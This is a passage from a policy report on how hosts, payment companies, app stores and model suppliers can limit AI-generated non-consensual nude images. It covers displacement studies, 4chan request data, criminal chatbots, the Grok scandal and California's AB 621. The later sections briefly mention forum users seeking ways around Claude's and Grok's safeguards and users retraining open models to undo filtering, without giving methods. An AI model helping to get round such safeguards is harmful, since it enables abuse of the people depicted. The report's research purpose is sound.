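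The timing on Website A makes it hard to attribute the increase to the closure. Posts in its deepfake section began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before either the vote or the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with a starting date of 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but the test statistic, which divides the squared gaps after the date by those before it, rose from 79 to 635.

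They take this as a sign that the result is robust, and suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. It also shows that March is a better starting point than late April. The closure can't have caused an increase that began about seven weeks earlier, though it may have helped sustain that increase.

On Website B, new contributors arrived soon after the closure, but the number of posts tagged as AI-generated fell slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply. People looking for a replacement for MrDeepFakes would probably not have waited that long to post. The tag is also an imperfect measure of synthetic NCII because it includes AI pictures of fictional people. The site had introduced it only recently, so its use might have been growing anyway. Some users may also have switched to it from "Celebrities", which would raise one tag's count and lower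 the other's even if their uploads hadn't changed.

The timing fits best on 4chan, where requests rose above the estimate soon after 28 April. But the whole site had been offline from 14 to 25 April, and posting didn't return to its previous trend until about 19 May. Some of the early increase could be requests that people had saved up, although that wouldn't explain a gap lasting for months. The placebo test included only ten boards, so the lowest possible *p*-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study counts the result as significant because it reached that minimum, but ranking first of ten is only weak evidence of an unusual change.

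AI tools were also improving throughout the period, which would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in one for, say, amateur photographs. The ordinary sections can therefore correct for changes that affected the whole site but not for changes specific to AI. The placebo tests don't solve this, because they show only that the deepfake section behaved unusually. Other events also happened in the same months, including Civitai's 22 May ban on models of real people.

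Even an exact estimate for these three sites would leave out the rest of the web. The study didn't follow individual people from one site to another, and it had no weekly figures for MrDeepFakes to show how much activity had disappeared. A rough comparison suggests that the growth elsewhere wasn't only activity transferred from MrDeepFakes. That site had 43,000 videos in late 2023, an average of about 145 uploads for each week it had existed, and Website A alone gained about five times that many posts a week. But a post may be a single picture rather than a video, and uploads to MrDeepFakes were probably well above that average by 2025.

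The study also counted people who posted, but most of the 1.5 billion views on MrDeepFakes presumably came from people who only watched. If the closure took down a video of a woman and nobody uploaded it again, she benefited, no matter how many new pictures of other people appeared on Website A.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's claim that the law and the closure did not suppress activity on the three sites is better supported. If fear of prosecution had spread widely, the deepfake sections should have declined compared with ordinary pornography, and none clearly did. This isn't very surprising, because Website A appears to ignore requests to remove material and posts on 4chan disappear within days. The move from MrDeepFakes to such places, if it happened, could also have made matters worse for some victims. MrDeepFakes officially restricted its content to celebrities, even if it often failed to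 enforce the rule, while the 4chan requests mostly concerned people the posters knew.

### Sex advertising after FOSTA-SESTA

Research on online sex advertising comes closer to measuring displacement directly. On 21 March 2018, the US Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a package of laws that exposed websites to lawsuits and prosecution if they knowingly assisted sex trafficking. The two biggest places to advertise sex soon closed. The classified advertising site Craigslist removed its personal ads on 23 March, and the Department of Justice seized Backpage, the larger of the two, on 6 April.

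*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) uses counts of ads on 14 other advertising sites in 153 American cities. Some cities had relied on Backpage and Craigslist much more than others. After the closures, the other sites grew most in the cities that had lost the most ads, a pattern that had not appeared before. This suggests that the closures pushed advertisers to those sites.

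For every ad that a city lost, other sites gained an average of 0.4 ads over the months that followed. The figure rose to 0.73 in the seventh month, so about a quarter of the lost ads still had no replacement on the sites in the data. This ratio is an estimate of *d*, the share of the blocked activity that resumes elsewhere, in the simple calculation introduced earlier. The true effect on advertisers might have been smaller, because someone who used to post on one large site may have switched to several smaller ones, or larger if advertisers did the reverse.

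More than 75% of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction. At least two of the remaining sites moved their registration from the United States to Europe in 2018. Customers had little trouble finding the alternatives. Google searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" rose at least fourfold in late April, and nearly all the remaining sites in the data appeared in the top 20 results. The alternatives also looked and worked much like the sites they replaced.

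Zeng and colleagues then used the same comparison between cities to look for offline effects. They estimated a 2.5% fall in reported trafficking cases, a 5.7% rise in prostitution arrests, a 1.6% fall in killings of women and a 2% rise in reported rapes. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Arrests partly reflect how actively police enforce the law, and reports of trafficking are a poor measure of how much occurs, so the study could have missed some real changes. The figures also provide little evidence of how the closures affected sex workers' incomes and working conditions.

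### Blocking one piracy site or many

The best evidence that displacement can be limited comes from film and television piracy in the United Kingdom. Courts there ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block certain sites. The first order, in 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, which had about 3.7 million British users. A second order covered 19 sites in November 2013, and a third covered 53 more a year later.

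In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) used records of many British people's online activity to compare heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users. After The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users made more visits to other pirate sites and to sites that sell virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around a block. They did not use legal services more. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016) found that the Pirate Bay block had only a small effect on total piracy.

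The two larger blocks worked better. Affected users pirated less and increased their use of paid streaming services by 7–12%. None of the three orders removed any films from the internet, and a VPN could get around all of them equally well, so Danaher and colleagues think the difference came from the effort of finding and learning to use another site. Most users already know another site when one is blocked, but when dozens are blocked, many don't know any that still work. Unfamiliar pirate sites can also be unpleasant to use or carry malicious software.

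Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 equally well-known sites and each user knows three of them. If one site closes, everyone still knows at least two. If ten close, about 11% of users have lost all three. If 15 close, 40% have, and if 19 close, 85% have. Closing the last ten sites therefore cuts off far more users than closing the first ten. In reality some sites are much better known than others, so closing the ten best-known might cut off more than 11% of users.

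The effect of a closure also depends on whether the site stored files or only linked to them. Danaher and colleagues discuss two other cases in which the authorities shut down a site completely. Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, and when it closed in 2012, links to those files on many other sites stopped working. Studies found that sales of major films increased. Kino.to, a popular German site, only linked to films stored elsewhere. After it closed, several new sites soon offered similar links, and total piracy did not fall.

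Like the experiment with film searches, this research is linked to film-industry funding, which Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed in an earlier version of the blocking study. Danaher told TorrentFreak (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*) that he is guaranteed the right to publish whatever he finds. The industry would not have wanted the finding about The Pirate Bay, and that is some reason to trust the other findings.

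As with search rankings, the results may not fully apply to fake nudes, because these have no lawful substitute. Some people will also pay to get around a block. When an internet provider blocked MrDeepFakes in 2021, one member wrote that he would add the cost of a VPN to his monthly budget.

### Drug markets

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first successful anonymous online market for drugs. It used Bitcoin for payment and the Tor network to hide its location, so it depended on few of the companies that could cut off an ordinary website. The police closed it in October 2013, arrested its operator and confiscated the money it was holding for customers.

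*Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) cites reports, made within weeks of Silk Road's closure, that sellers and buyers had moved to two existing competitors or started their own markets. Silk Road 2.0 opened about a month after the closure. Its founders were former sellers and administrators of the original, and included undercover police.

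Soska and Christin repeatedly copied the markets' pages and used customer reviews to estimate sales. By June 2015, 15 of the 16 markets they analysed in detail had closed. Police had seized six, two had shut voluntarily, and the operators of the other seven had apparently run off with customers' money. Yet 28 markets were active when the study was written up, and the trade as a whole had recovered from each shock. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that the researchers put the trade's turnover at $300,000 to $500,000 a day.

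Sellers helped the trade recover by operating on several markets at once, usually with the same products, so they could continue on the others if one closed. Most sellers were small businesses, each with total sales under $10,000 over the whole study. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, cite earlier researchers' criticism that police action may also have advertised the markets to new customers.

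Pursuing the sellers may work better. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2019 study of police action against a number of online drug suppliers, which left the markets they sold on open. Illegal sales fell without a matching increase on other sites. The equivalent for MrDeepFakes would have been to pursue the 657 accounts behind most of its videos. This approach would do less against nudify services, because their customers make the pictures themselves and need no skilled seller.

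### When displacement is partial

Displacement was least complete when substitutes were hard to find. Users of The Pirate Bay and Backpage could find one with a single search, but it was harder for British pirates who lost access to dozens of sites. A search engine could therefore make a shutdown more effective by delisting the obvious replacements at the same time. This would have mattered a great deal in April 2018, when many people were searching for an alternative to Backpage.

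Some closures also destroy things that take time to rebuild, such as Megaupload's files and probably the technical advice on r/deepfakes. Backups can prevent such losses. The operators of MrDeepFakes reported losing data, while the owner of Kiwi Farms had kept his. Operators can keep a copy more easily if an intermediary gives them weeks of notice. Users who are warned can also make copies, as Civitai's users did when they copied its models to Hugging Face.

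As at Kiwi Farms, committed users are more likely than casual ones to follow a service when it moves, and they can still do much of the harm. If 10% of a site's users make half of its fake nudes, and all of them follow the site but only a fifth of the other users do, the site loses 72% of its users but the number of pictures falls by only 40%. These figures are invented and assume that people's habits don't change, but they show why a count of lost users can overstate the reduction in harm.

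When an intermediary acts against nudify services one at a time, many of their users will probably switch to another service. ISD found 181 sites that sell nearly the same product. Customers may lose some unused credits, but they have no video collection or acquaintances to leave behind, and free images let them try another site before paying. Promoters on X also look for customers of tools that have closed. However, nobody has measured how many users switch, and some who used a service on impulse presumably don't replace it.

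Recovery usually takes time, even when it is nearly complete. Attacks by booters returned to normal within weeks of most police operations, while the ads lost from Backpage and Craigslist took about half a year to reappear elsewhere. A two-month study would have made the closure of Backpage look much more successful than it was. But the delay is also a benefit, because over the months Zeng and colleagues studied, other sites replaced an average of only 0.4 ads for each one lost, so most of the lost advertising was missing for at least part of that time. Intermediaries can extend such a delay by watching for replacements and cutting them off while they are still small.

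## Uses that never pass through these companies

Someone who makes fake nudes at home with a downloaded model doesn't need a web host, a card processor or an app store, so none of these companies can cut them off. Volunteers who make the pictures for strangers are nearly as hard to reach, and so are people who pass model files directly to each other. An intermediary may have a role when someone first downloads the model and again if the picture appears on a social network, but there may be no company to complain to in between.

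### What it takes to make images at home

Ding and colleagues describe the face-swapping programs of the 2010s as hard to use and inconsistent. Later image models gave better results but often needed an add-on trained on photos of the target, which made celebrities the easiest targets. By early 2026 the add-on was no longer necessary, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone*.

According to the same study, generating still images takes about 8 GB of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. Video takes about 24 GB, which many users still don't have. Installing the software takes some patience but no knowledge of machine learning, because other users have written guides for beginners. People without a suitable computer have to use someone else's.

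### Requests on 4chan

The best evidence on people who make these images for others comes from 4chan's board for adult requests, where activity had already increased in 2025. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covers 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026, containing 49,874 images and videos.

The researchers used software to pick out sexual images and look for signs of AI generation. They used a separate detector to look for real photos in which someone had changed only the clothing. They checked 200 videos by hand and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 videos. Together with 15,902 images, this came to 24,105 items of synthetic NCII, or about 590 a day.

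Private individuals were the targets in 55.8% of the items. The researchers call this a significant shift from the 4.7% found in earlier studies. But earlier research concentrated on sites that favoured celebrities, and MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrity targets. Six weeks of data from a different site can't show how much the choice of targets has changed overall. The software that separated celebrities from private individuals was also only 88% accurate on 100 test images.

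The requests are better evidence of whom users want to target:

| Target | Requests | Answered in the same thread |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 4,261 | 1,074 (25%) |
| Private individuals | 12,615 | 2,740 (22%) |
| Total | 16,876 | 3,814 (23%) |

A request counted as answered if the software found a fake of the same person in the thread. The true rate is probably higher, because the software could miss unclear faces and the researchers couldn't see pictures that people sent privately.

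Most people on the board post anonymously, but 61 named accounts posted at least five fakes each. Together they supplied 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and one account posted 780. These volunteers also encouraged demand by starting the five threads that attracted the most requests. Some accepted only private individuals as targets, and some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the person making the request, which could make the picture more harmful. Seventeen gave other users technical advice, so removing the busiest accounts wouldn't remove all the skills they had passed on.

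### The companies these users still rely on

The researchers also used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each item. It attributed just over 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers left edited photos out of this analysis because the detector often misclassifies them as real.

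These figures show that open-weight models are important, but not how many of the images people made on their own computers. A commercial nudify site that runs Stable Diffusion could leave the same traces in a picture. Users of the board also shared links to nudify sites and to general-purpose services such as Grok and Meta AI. The share of the board's images that no intermediary could have prevented is therefore unknown.

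Other links led to file-hosting services, where people could collect finished pictures, and to private groups on Discord and Telegram. Some volunteers used their free work to advertise paid commissions. A payment company could close the account of someone who sells commissions, and a file host could delete the pictures, but neither would stop that person from making more.

4chan has more control over these exchanges than any other company. It could delete requests before anyone answered them, which would be more useful than removing pictures afterwards. But the research describes a site with little meaningful moderation, and pressure on 4chan would have to come from its suppliers or the law.

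### Programs by independent developers

In a 2025 paper, Ding and Suresh argue that policy on synthetic content pays too little attention to tools made outside the large AI companies. Since 2017, independent programmers have published face-swapping and undressing programs that others can copy and build on. A search of GitHub, a code-sharing site, returned about 7,200 deepfake projects. They also cite a count of more than 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes to order.

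Safeguards at a large AI company don't affect these programs. Labelling their output as artificial does little for the person depicted, because many of the images are already obviously fake and still do harm. Ding and Suresh also point out that methods for finding sexual images of children don't transfer easily to adults. Police hold databases of known child abuse images, which are always illegal, but a picture of an adult doesn't show whether she consented.

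The 4chan data suggest that the large developers now matter more than they did when hobbyists wrote most of the software. Stable Diffusion, Flux and Wan came from companies that could choose what to exclude from the training data and how thoroughly to test a model before release. Wan's developers say they filtered out inappropriate material, but users have since retrained the model to produce it. The filtering may still have delayed misuse or restricted it to people with more skill.

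### Criminal chatbots

Criminals have tried to sell language models as a service too. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots sold in 2023 for writing malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums and identified 14 such services, with prices of up to $199 a month. WormGPT, the most notable, received $28,325 in cryptocurrency in about eight weeks.

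The researchers obtained access to nine of the services, and five of these had stopped working by March 2024. Two became unavailable when the websites hosting them shut down. The other three were advertised as free of the usual restrictions but relied on models run by OpenAI, which imposed such restrictions. They failed because OpenAI retired those models in a routine product change, which suggests that a model supplier can be an effective chokepoint when it runs the model itself.

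An operator can avoid this dependence by using an open-weight model. A follow-up study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face. That number greatly overstates criminal use because it includes general-purpose models whose developers had not added safeguards, one of which had more than 19 million downloads.

The researchers linked 98 of the models to 52 web applications. Thirty-seven of the applications offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some charged a subscription, so payment companies and hosts could still act against them. But a third of the models also had copies on other model-sharing sites, and experienced users of underground forums were teaching others to build their own chatbots instead of buying access.

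More recent evidence suggests that few criminals found the specialised chatbots worth having. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) analysed discussions on cybercrime forums up to July 2026. Developers advertised such products on most of the major forums until late 2024, but interest had already begun to fade. The apparent makers of one product withdrew it, admitting that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on a freely available model.

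Forum users now mostly prefer mainstream products. From January 2026, many adopted Anthropic's Claude for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. They complained that ways around safeguards were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Some switched to running open-weight models on their own computers, but others found these slower and less useful.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards discourage large-scale misuse even when a determined person can defeat them. Their data come from public forums, so they may have missed skilled groups that keep successful methods to themselves. The data also describe forum users' behavior rather than the models' capabilities. If open-weight models become good enough for these users' purposes, the companies that run closed models will lose much of their influence.

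### Whether money changes hands

Payment companies can act only where there is a payment, and that payment may be unrelated to the model. The table compares several kinds of misuse by someone who already has a model at home.

| Misuse | Payment | Companies that might still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | From the victim to the fraudster | Banks, payment companies, social networks |
| Fake nudes made on commission | From the customer to the maker | Payment companies, chat services |
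| Harassment with fake nudes | Usually none | The site or chat service where the pictures appear |
| Sexual abuse imagery of children | Not necessarily any | Hosts and chat services that look for it |
| Fake nudes that the maker keeps private | None | Probably none |

Fraudsters may get their model for free, but they still have to collect money from their victims, so a bank can interrupt the crime without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the messages. In the forum discussions that Hughes and colleagues examined, criminals used AI mainly for low-level fraud and money-making schemes such as spam websites and romance scams. These schemes also depend on search engines, social networks or advertising companies, so intermediaries have many opportunities to intervene.

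Someone who generates a picture to humiliate a classmate doesn't need to make money from it. Much of the harm comes when other people see the picture, often through a social network or chat service. That company can remove the picture and close the account, but usually only after someone has seen and reported it. If the maker instead shows people the picture on a phone, no such company has a chance to intervene.

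Evidence is limited on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children that never passes through these companies. Hughes and colleagues cite a study which found that abuse communities were retraining models themselves, partly to get around built-in restrictions. Payment companies have nothing to block when people do this and exchange the results without charge. Some related services are commercial, however, and can lose their host or their card payments. One sexual role-play chatbot in the 2025 study by Lin and colleagues cost from $19.99 a month, and its operator had begun removing prompts that involved child abuse after they were reported.

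### Grok as a substitute

People who lose access to a nudify service may be able to use a mainstream chatbot instead of learning to run a model at home, as the Grok scandal showed. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos with Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and reported that Grok's output had exceeded the collections of deepfakes on other websites.

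The higher estimate works out to about 270,000 images a day, more than 400 times the rate on the 4chan board. The comparison is loose because the Grok total includes pictures of people in bikinis, while the 4chan researchers counted explicit material on a single board. Even so, a closed model with weak safeguards evidently produced far more abusive images in those 11 days than these volunteers could have.

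Grok was easy to use and already part of a popular social network. It could also post the altered picture as a public reply to the woman's own post, which a program running on a user's own computer can't do. Some users may have wanted that audience more than the picture, so they might not all have used a nudify site if Grok had refused.

xAI's safeguards then reduced the abuse, but problems continued. In June 2026, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which describes an investigation by WIRED. People were also openly sharing ways around the restrictions. The pictures may have been old ones, so their presence doesn't show how often the safeguards failed after January.

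A company that runs its own model can also act against individual users. In July 2026, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

But this control helps only if the company wants to use it. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). If other companies did what the lawsuits allege, cutting off nudify services would achieve much less.

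### Casual and committed offenders

Intermediaries can still limit misuse if most offenders would never go to the trouble of running a model at home. Many of the roughly 40 million people who visit nudify sites each month presumably lack the equipment or skill to do so. Requests to Grok fell sharply once it stopped fulfilling them, which suggests that many users had been acting on impulse, but nobody has tracked whether those users went elsewhere.

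At their present capacity, volunteers couldn't replace the commercial services. The 4chan board answered about 2,800 requests a month. If just 1% of the nudify sites' monthly visitors went there instead and made one request each, the board would receive about 400,000 more requests a month. Most would get no answer, and some requesters would probably lose interest while waiting. Volunteers could serve more people by teaching them to make the images themselves, which some already do.

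Losing many casual users may not reduce the harm in proportion, though, since committed users make more pictures. But the number of pictures doesn't fully measure the harm either, since a teenager who makes one picture of a classmate and sends it around the school may do more damage than a hobbyist with hundreds of pictures of film stars.

Police and schools could record how each fake nude was made, whether the maker paid, and whether the maker had used another service before. These records would give an estimate of *s*, the share of harm that depends on an intermediary. They would still be biased, because people who run models at home may be harder to catch than people who leave an account and a payment record with a website.

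Customer records from a seized nudify service would show how many people used it once and how many used it every week. With suitable privacy protections, investigators could check whether the same customers later appeared in another service's records. An anonymous survey could reach people who had switched to running a model at home, though some would lie or refuse to answer.

The 4chan researchers could also repeat their counts before and after a large group of nudify sites lost payment processing or hosting. A rise in requests would suggest that some customers had moved to the board, and the response rate would show whether volunteers were keeping up with the requests.

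Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices people charge for such images to measure how well safeguards work. One forum seller asked $1 for a single picture in 2023, about three times the average price on nudify websites a year later. One advertisement can't establish a trend, but regular price records could help evaluate a cut-off. If the price of commissions rose after the sites closed and stayed high, that would suggest home generation hadn't replaced them.

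## What the law requires of intermediaries

Most of the companies described so far cut off harmful services because of their own rules, bad publicity or pressure from a business partner, and few laws required them to. California has tried to change this with *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), usually called AB 621, which has been in force since January 2026. It lets people sue a company that keeps supplying a nudify service after receiving evidence about that service.

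### How California's AB 621 works

A 2019 California law already let people sue anyone who made and disclosed a sexual deepfake of them without their consent. AB 621 extends liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the making or disclosure of these images. The bill's sponsor, San Francisco city attorney David Chiu, complained that the older law didn't reach companies that help nudify websites operate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

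It is hard to prove what a large company knew about one customer among millions. The law therefore sets out a procedure for telling the company:

1. A person depicted in a fake nude, or a public prosecutor, sends the supplier evidence that it serves a "deepfake pornography service" that breaks the law. The message must name the service, describe in general terms what the supplier does for it, and include the sender's contact details. If the supplier prominently displays a customer service email address or another reporting channel, the sender has to use it.
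2. The supplier has 30 days to take all necessary steps to stop supplying the service. A court can allow more time for an ongoing police investigation.
3. If the supplier hasn't stopped by then, the law presumes that it is unlawfully facilitating the service.
4. The depicted person or a prosecutor can sue the supplier.

The supplier can probably still rebut the presumption, since the law doesn't call it conclusive. It might do so by showing that the evidence was inadequate or that the people in the pictures had consented. But the 30 days can begin before any court rules on this, so the supplier must judge for itself and risk being wrong.

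A prosecutor who wins can collect $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the supplier acted with malice, and does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. A depicted person who was harmed can claim the defendant's profits, plus either her actual losses or a sum between $1,500 and $50,000. Malice raises that maximum to $250,000, and a court can add punitive damages.

These amounts are large compared with what most suppliers earn from a nudify service. If a host charged such a service $500 a month, a single $25,000 penalty would equal more than four years of that income.

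The law also makes it easier to sue the operators. AB 621 treats the operator of a nudify site as having disclosed a picture even if the site sent it to only one customer, as these sites normally do. Otherwise, the operator could argue that it never disclosed the picture to the public. The law presumes that the operator knew the person depicted hadn't consented, unless it can produce her express written consent. A notice telling customers to get consent is no defence, so it wouldn't protect the operators of the ten sites in the 2024 sample that had one.

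### Notices and deadlines

Thirty days gives the operator of a nudify site more than enough time to change web hosts, which takes hours or days. The law doesn't prevent the old host from warning its customer, and the new host gets another 30 days once someone notifies it. A site could keep moving in this way and hardly ever go offline.

The same deadline threatens a site's card payments more, because a new merchant account can take weeks to arrange and the old acquirer may keep some of the money. A prosecutor could also notify a site's host, CDN, payment company and sign-in provider on the same day, and the operator would then have to replace them all at about the same time.

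Only a depicted person or a prosecutor can start the 30-day period. Researchers and campaigners have found most of the known sites, but they would have to pass their evidence to a victim or a prosecutor. Victims often don't know which site made a picture, and Chiu told Mantzarlis that finding out is almost impossible (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). Prosecutors will probably send most of the useful notices, since they can investigate a site without waiting for a picture to surface.

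### What AB 621 doesn't cover

The 30-day procedure applies only if the "primary purpose" of the customer's service is to create sexual deepfakes. A website that advertises undressing clearly qualifies. Grok doesn't, regardless of how many women its users undressed in images, and neither does Hugging Face. A site like MrDeepFakes may not qualify either, because it mainly displayed finished deepfake videos and didn't create them.

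The law sets no test for a service's primary purpose. A court could look at the service's advertising, its design or what customers do with it, and these can conflict. AI Forensics set up ordinary image editors on Hugging Face, yet most of the requests were to sexualise a person. A plaintiff could still sue the supplier of a general-purpose editor for knowing or reckless facilitation, but without the presumption they would have to prove the supplier's state of mind.

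Federal law sets a second limit. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of information that someone else provides. AB 621 states that it does not apply to conduct Section 230 protects. A host could argue that a nudify website is information from its customer, and that a duty to take the site down treats the host as its publisher. The California law's effect on hosts and app stores therefore depends heavily on how federal courts interpret Section 230.

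The law separately exempts internet access providers from liability for merely carrying traffic or giving people access to a site, and it doesn't require them to do anything that would violate California's net neutrality rules. Broadband companies will therefore probably keep connecting California users to nudify sites. The exemption uses a definition written for companies that sell internet access, so it probably doesn't protect a CDN or a web host.

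TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill. It won some changes, including a clearer account of what counts as sufficient notice and confirmation that the duty covers only ongoing services, so a company can't be liable for a customer it no longer has. But it still objected to the core of the bill, which lets an individual or prosecutor sue any company that receives a notice and doesn't end its service within 30 days.

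The final text partly meets that objection. According to the committee, the July 2025 version let people send their evidence by customer service email but didn't list what a notice had to contain. Legislators later added the list, and apparently the exemption for access providers too, but kept the right to sue. A company that receives a doubtful notice still has a strong reason to drop the customer, because it risks a penalty if it waits for a court and is usually free to end the contract.

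### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

Chiu's office had already sued nudify operators directly, filing a case in August 2024 against the owners of 16 of the most-visited sites (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). One company, Briver LLC, later agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025).

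By February 2026, the city had served eight defendants, settled with two of them and expected to win by default against at least three others. Eleven of the original websites had closed, "at least in California", as Chiu put it to Mantzarlis. This was a good result for one city office, but it took 18 months, and many other sites were still running. Chiu said technology companies that help the trade needed to do more.

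On 16 July 2026, he sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. The apps were marketed mainly as face-swapping tools, but the city's investigators found that they could put a person's face on an explicit image or generate a fake nude. TechSpot reports that the city gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply. The city wanted the companies to remove the apps, stop processing payments for the developers and carry out regular reviews to keep out replacements.

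The letters fit parts of AB 621 well. A city attorney is one of the prosecutors who can send a notice, and an app store that lists an app and collects its payments plainly helps it operate. After the letters, neither company could easily claim not to know about these 13 apps. The city also had the right to sue without finding a victim.

Its weakest point is probably the apps' primary purpose. An app that swaps faces in holiday photos and can also make a nude might fall outside the 30-day procedure. It would be hard to argue that some of the 13 apps have such an innocent primary purpose. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, the website of one app with more than a million downloads displayed over a dozen styles of picture, many of them sexualised images of women. Another promised "free and uncensored" videos.

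The possible penalty is also uncertain, because AB 621 doesn't say what counts as one violation. If each app were one violation, Apple would owe $200,000 for its eight apps, a trivial amount for a company of its size. It would owe $25 million for 1,000 fake nudes if each image were a violation.

Google said it had removed all five of its apps. Apple removed three of its eight, began closing those developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix their apps or face removal. Its statement does not account for the eighth app. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) says that ten of the 13 apps remained available, but that count leaves out Google's removals.

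The deadline passed in mid-August, and there appears to be no public report of the city suing either company since. The letters got at least eight apps removed, but the October and November investigations of the app stores showed that the wider problem remained. In December, Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, dismissed Apple's revised guidelines as the minimum and called for attorneys general to hold the app stores accountable. Sherman directs campaigns for UltraViolet Action, a feminist group. It had organised a similar appeal in May, which 55 organisations supported, according to the digital-rights group EPIC (2026).

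### Why the city stressed payments

Malwarebytes explains that the city emphasised Apple's and Google's payment systems and their share of each sale, rather than relying only on the fact that they list the apps, to get around Section 230. Courts have often protected app stores as distributors of other people's software, but taking the customer's money goes beyond what an ordinary publisher of information does.

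A dispute about gambling apps will test this argument. People who lost money on virtual slot machines have been suing Apple, Google and Meta since 2020. They say the companies broke state gambling laws by selling the chips used in the games and taking a commission. According to MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps*, Judge Edward Davila ruled in 2022 that Section 230 blocked some of their theories, but not the one about payments. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the first appeal on procedural grounds in 2024. Davila again allowed the payment claims to proceed, and the companies appealed a second time.

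In its opening brief, Apple (2026) argues that any duty concerning the payments comes from its role as a publisher of apps, and that the claims would require it to monitor what it publishes. It also describes its payment system as a neutral tool available to every developer. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank supporting the companies, adds that a business doesn't aid a wrong merely because some customers misuse its generally available service.

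The players answer that they are suing the companies as sellers. EPIC argues on its *In re* page about the case that Section 230 should apply only if a claim would make a company monitor and remove other people's content, and only if that duty comes from the company's role as a publisher. EPIC's *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026) warns that a win for the app stores would give them an immunity that other payment processors don't have.

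AB 621 has some advantages over the gambling claims under this test. A supplier learns about a particular service from a notice, so it doesn't have to search its whole store. TechFreedom's point about generally available services is also somewhat weaker once a company knows exactly which customer is breaking the law. But San Francisco also asked for regular reviews to catch replacement apps, which looks much more like the monitoring duty Apple objects to.

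The court could also split the two functions, as Davila did in 2022. Apple might then have to stop processing a nudify app's payments without having to remove the app. A developer could respond by making the app free and selling credits on a website. The city would have a better chance of stopping sales through the store than of getting the app removed. The appeal was still pending in July 2026 and seems not to have been decided since.

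### The Pornhub case against Visa

Visa's position is different from Apple's because it doesn't list or host anything. A lawsuit over Pornhub tests how much a payment company has to know and do before it becomes responsible for a merchant. Serena Fleites sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, then called MindGeek, in 2021 over a sexually explicit video of her made when she was 13. The case has taken several turns:

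- **July 2022:** Judge Cormac Carney let some claims against Visa proceed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child* (2022). Less than a week later, Visa announced that it was cutting off MindGeek's advertising business, as The Washington Times (2022) reported.
- **September 2025:** Another judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed all the claims against Visa. Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the court refused to base a trafficking conspiracy on passive commercial conduct.
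- **9 July 2026:** After the plaintiffs had added to their allegations, Hsu let their main federal claim proceed. It accuses Visa of conspiring to violate the law against sex trafficking. He also allowed a claim under California's unfair competition law but rejected several other state claims.

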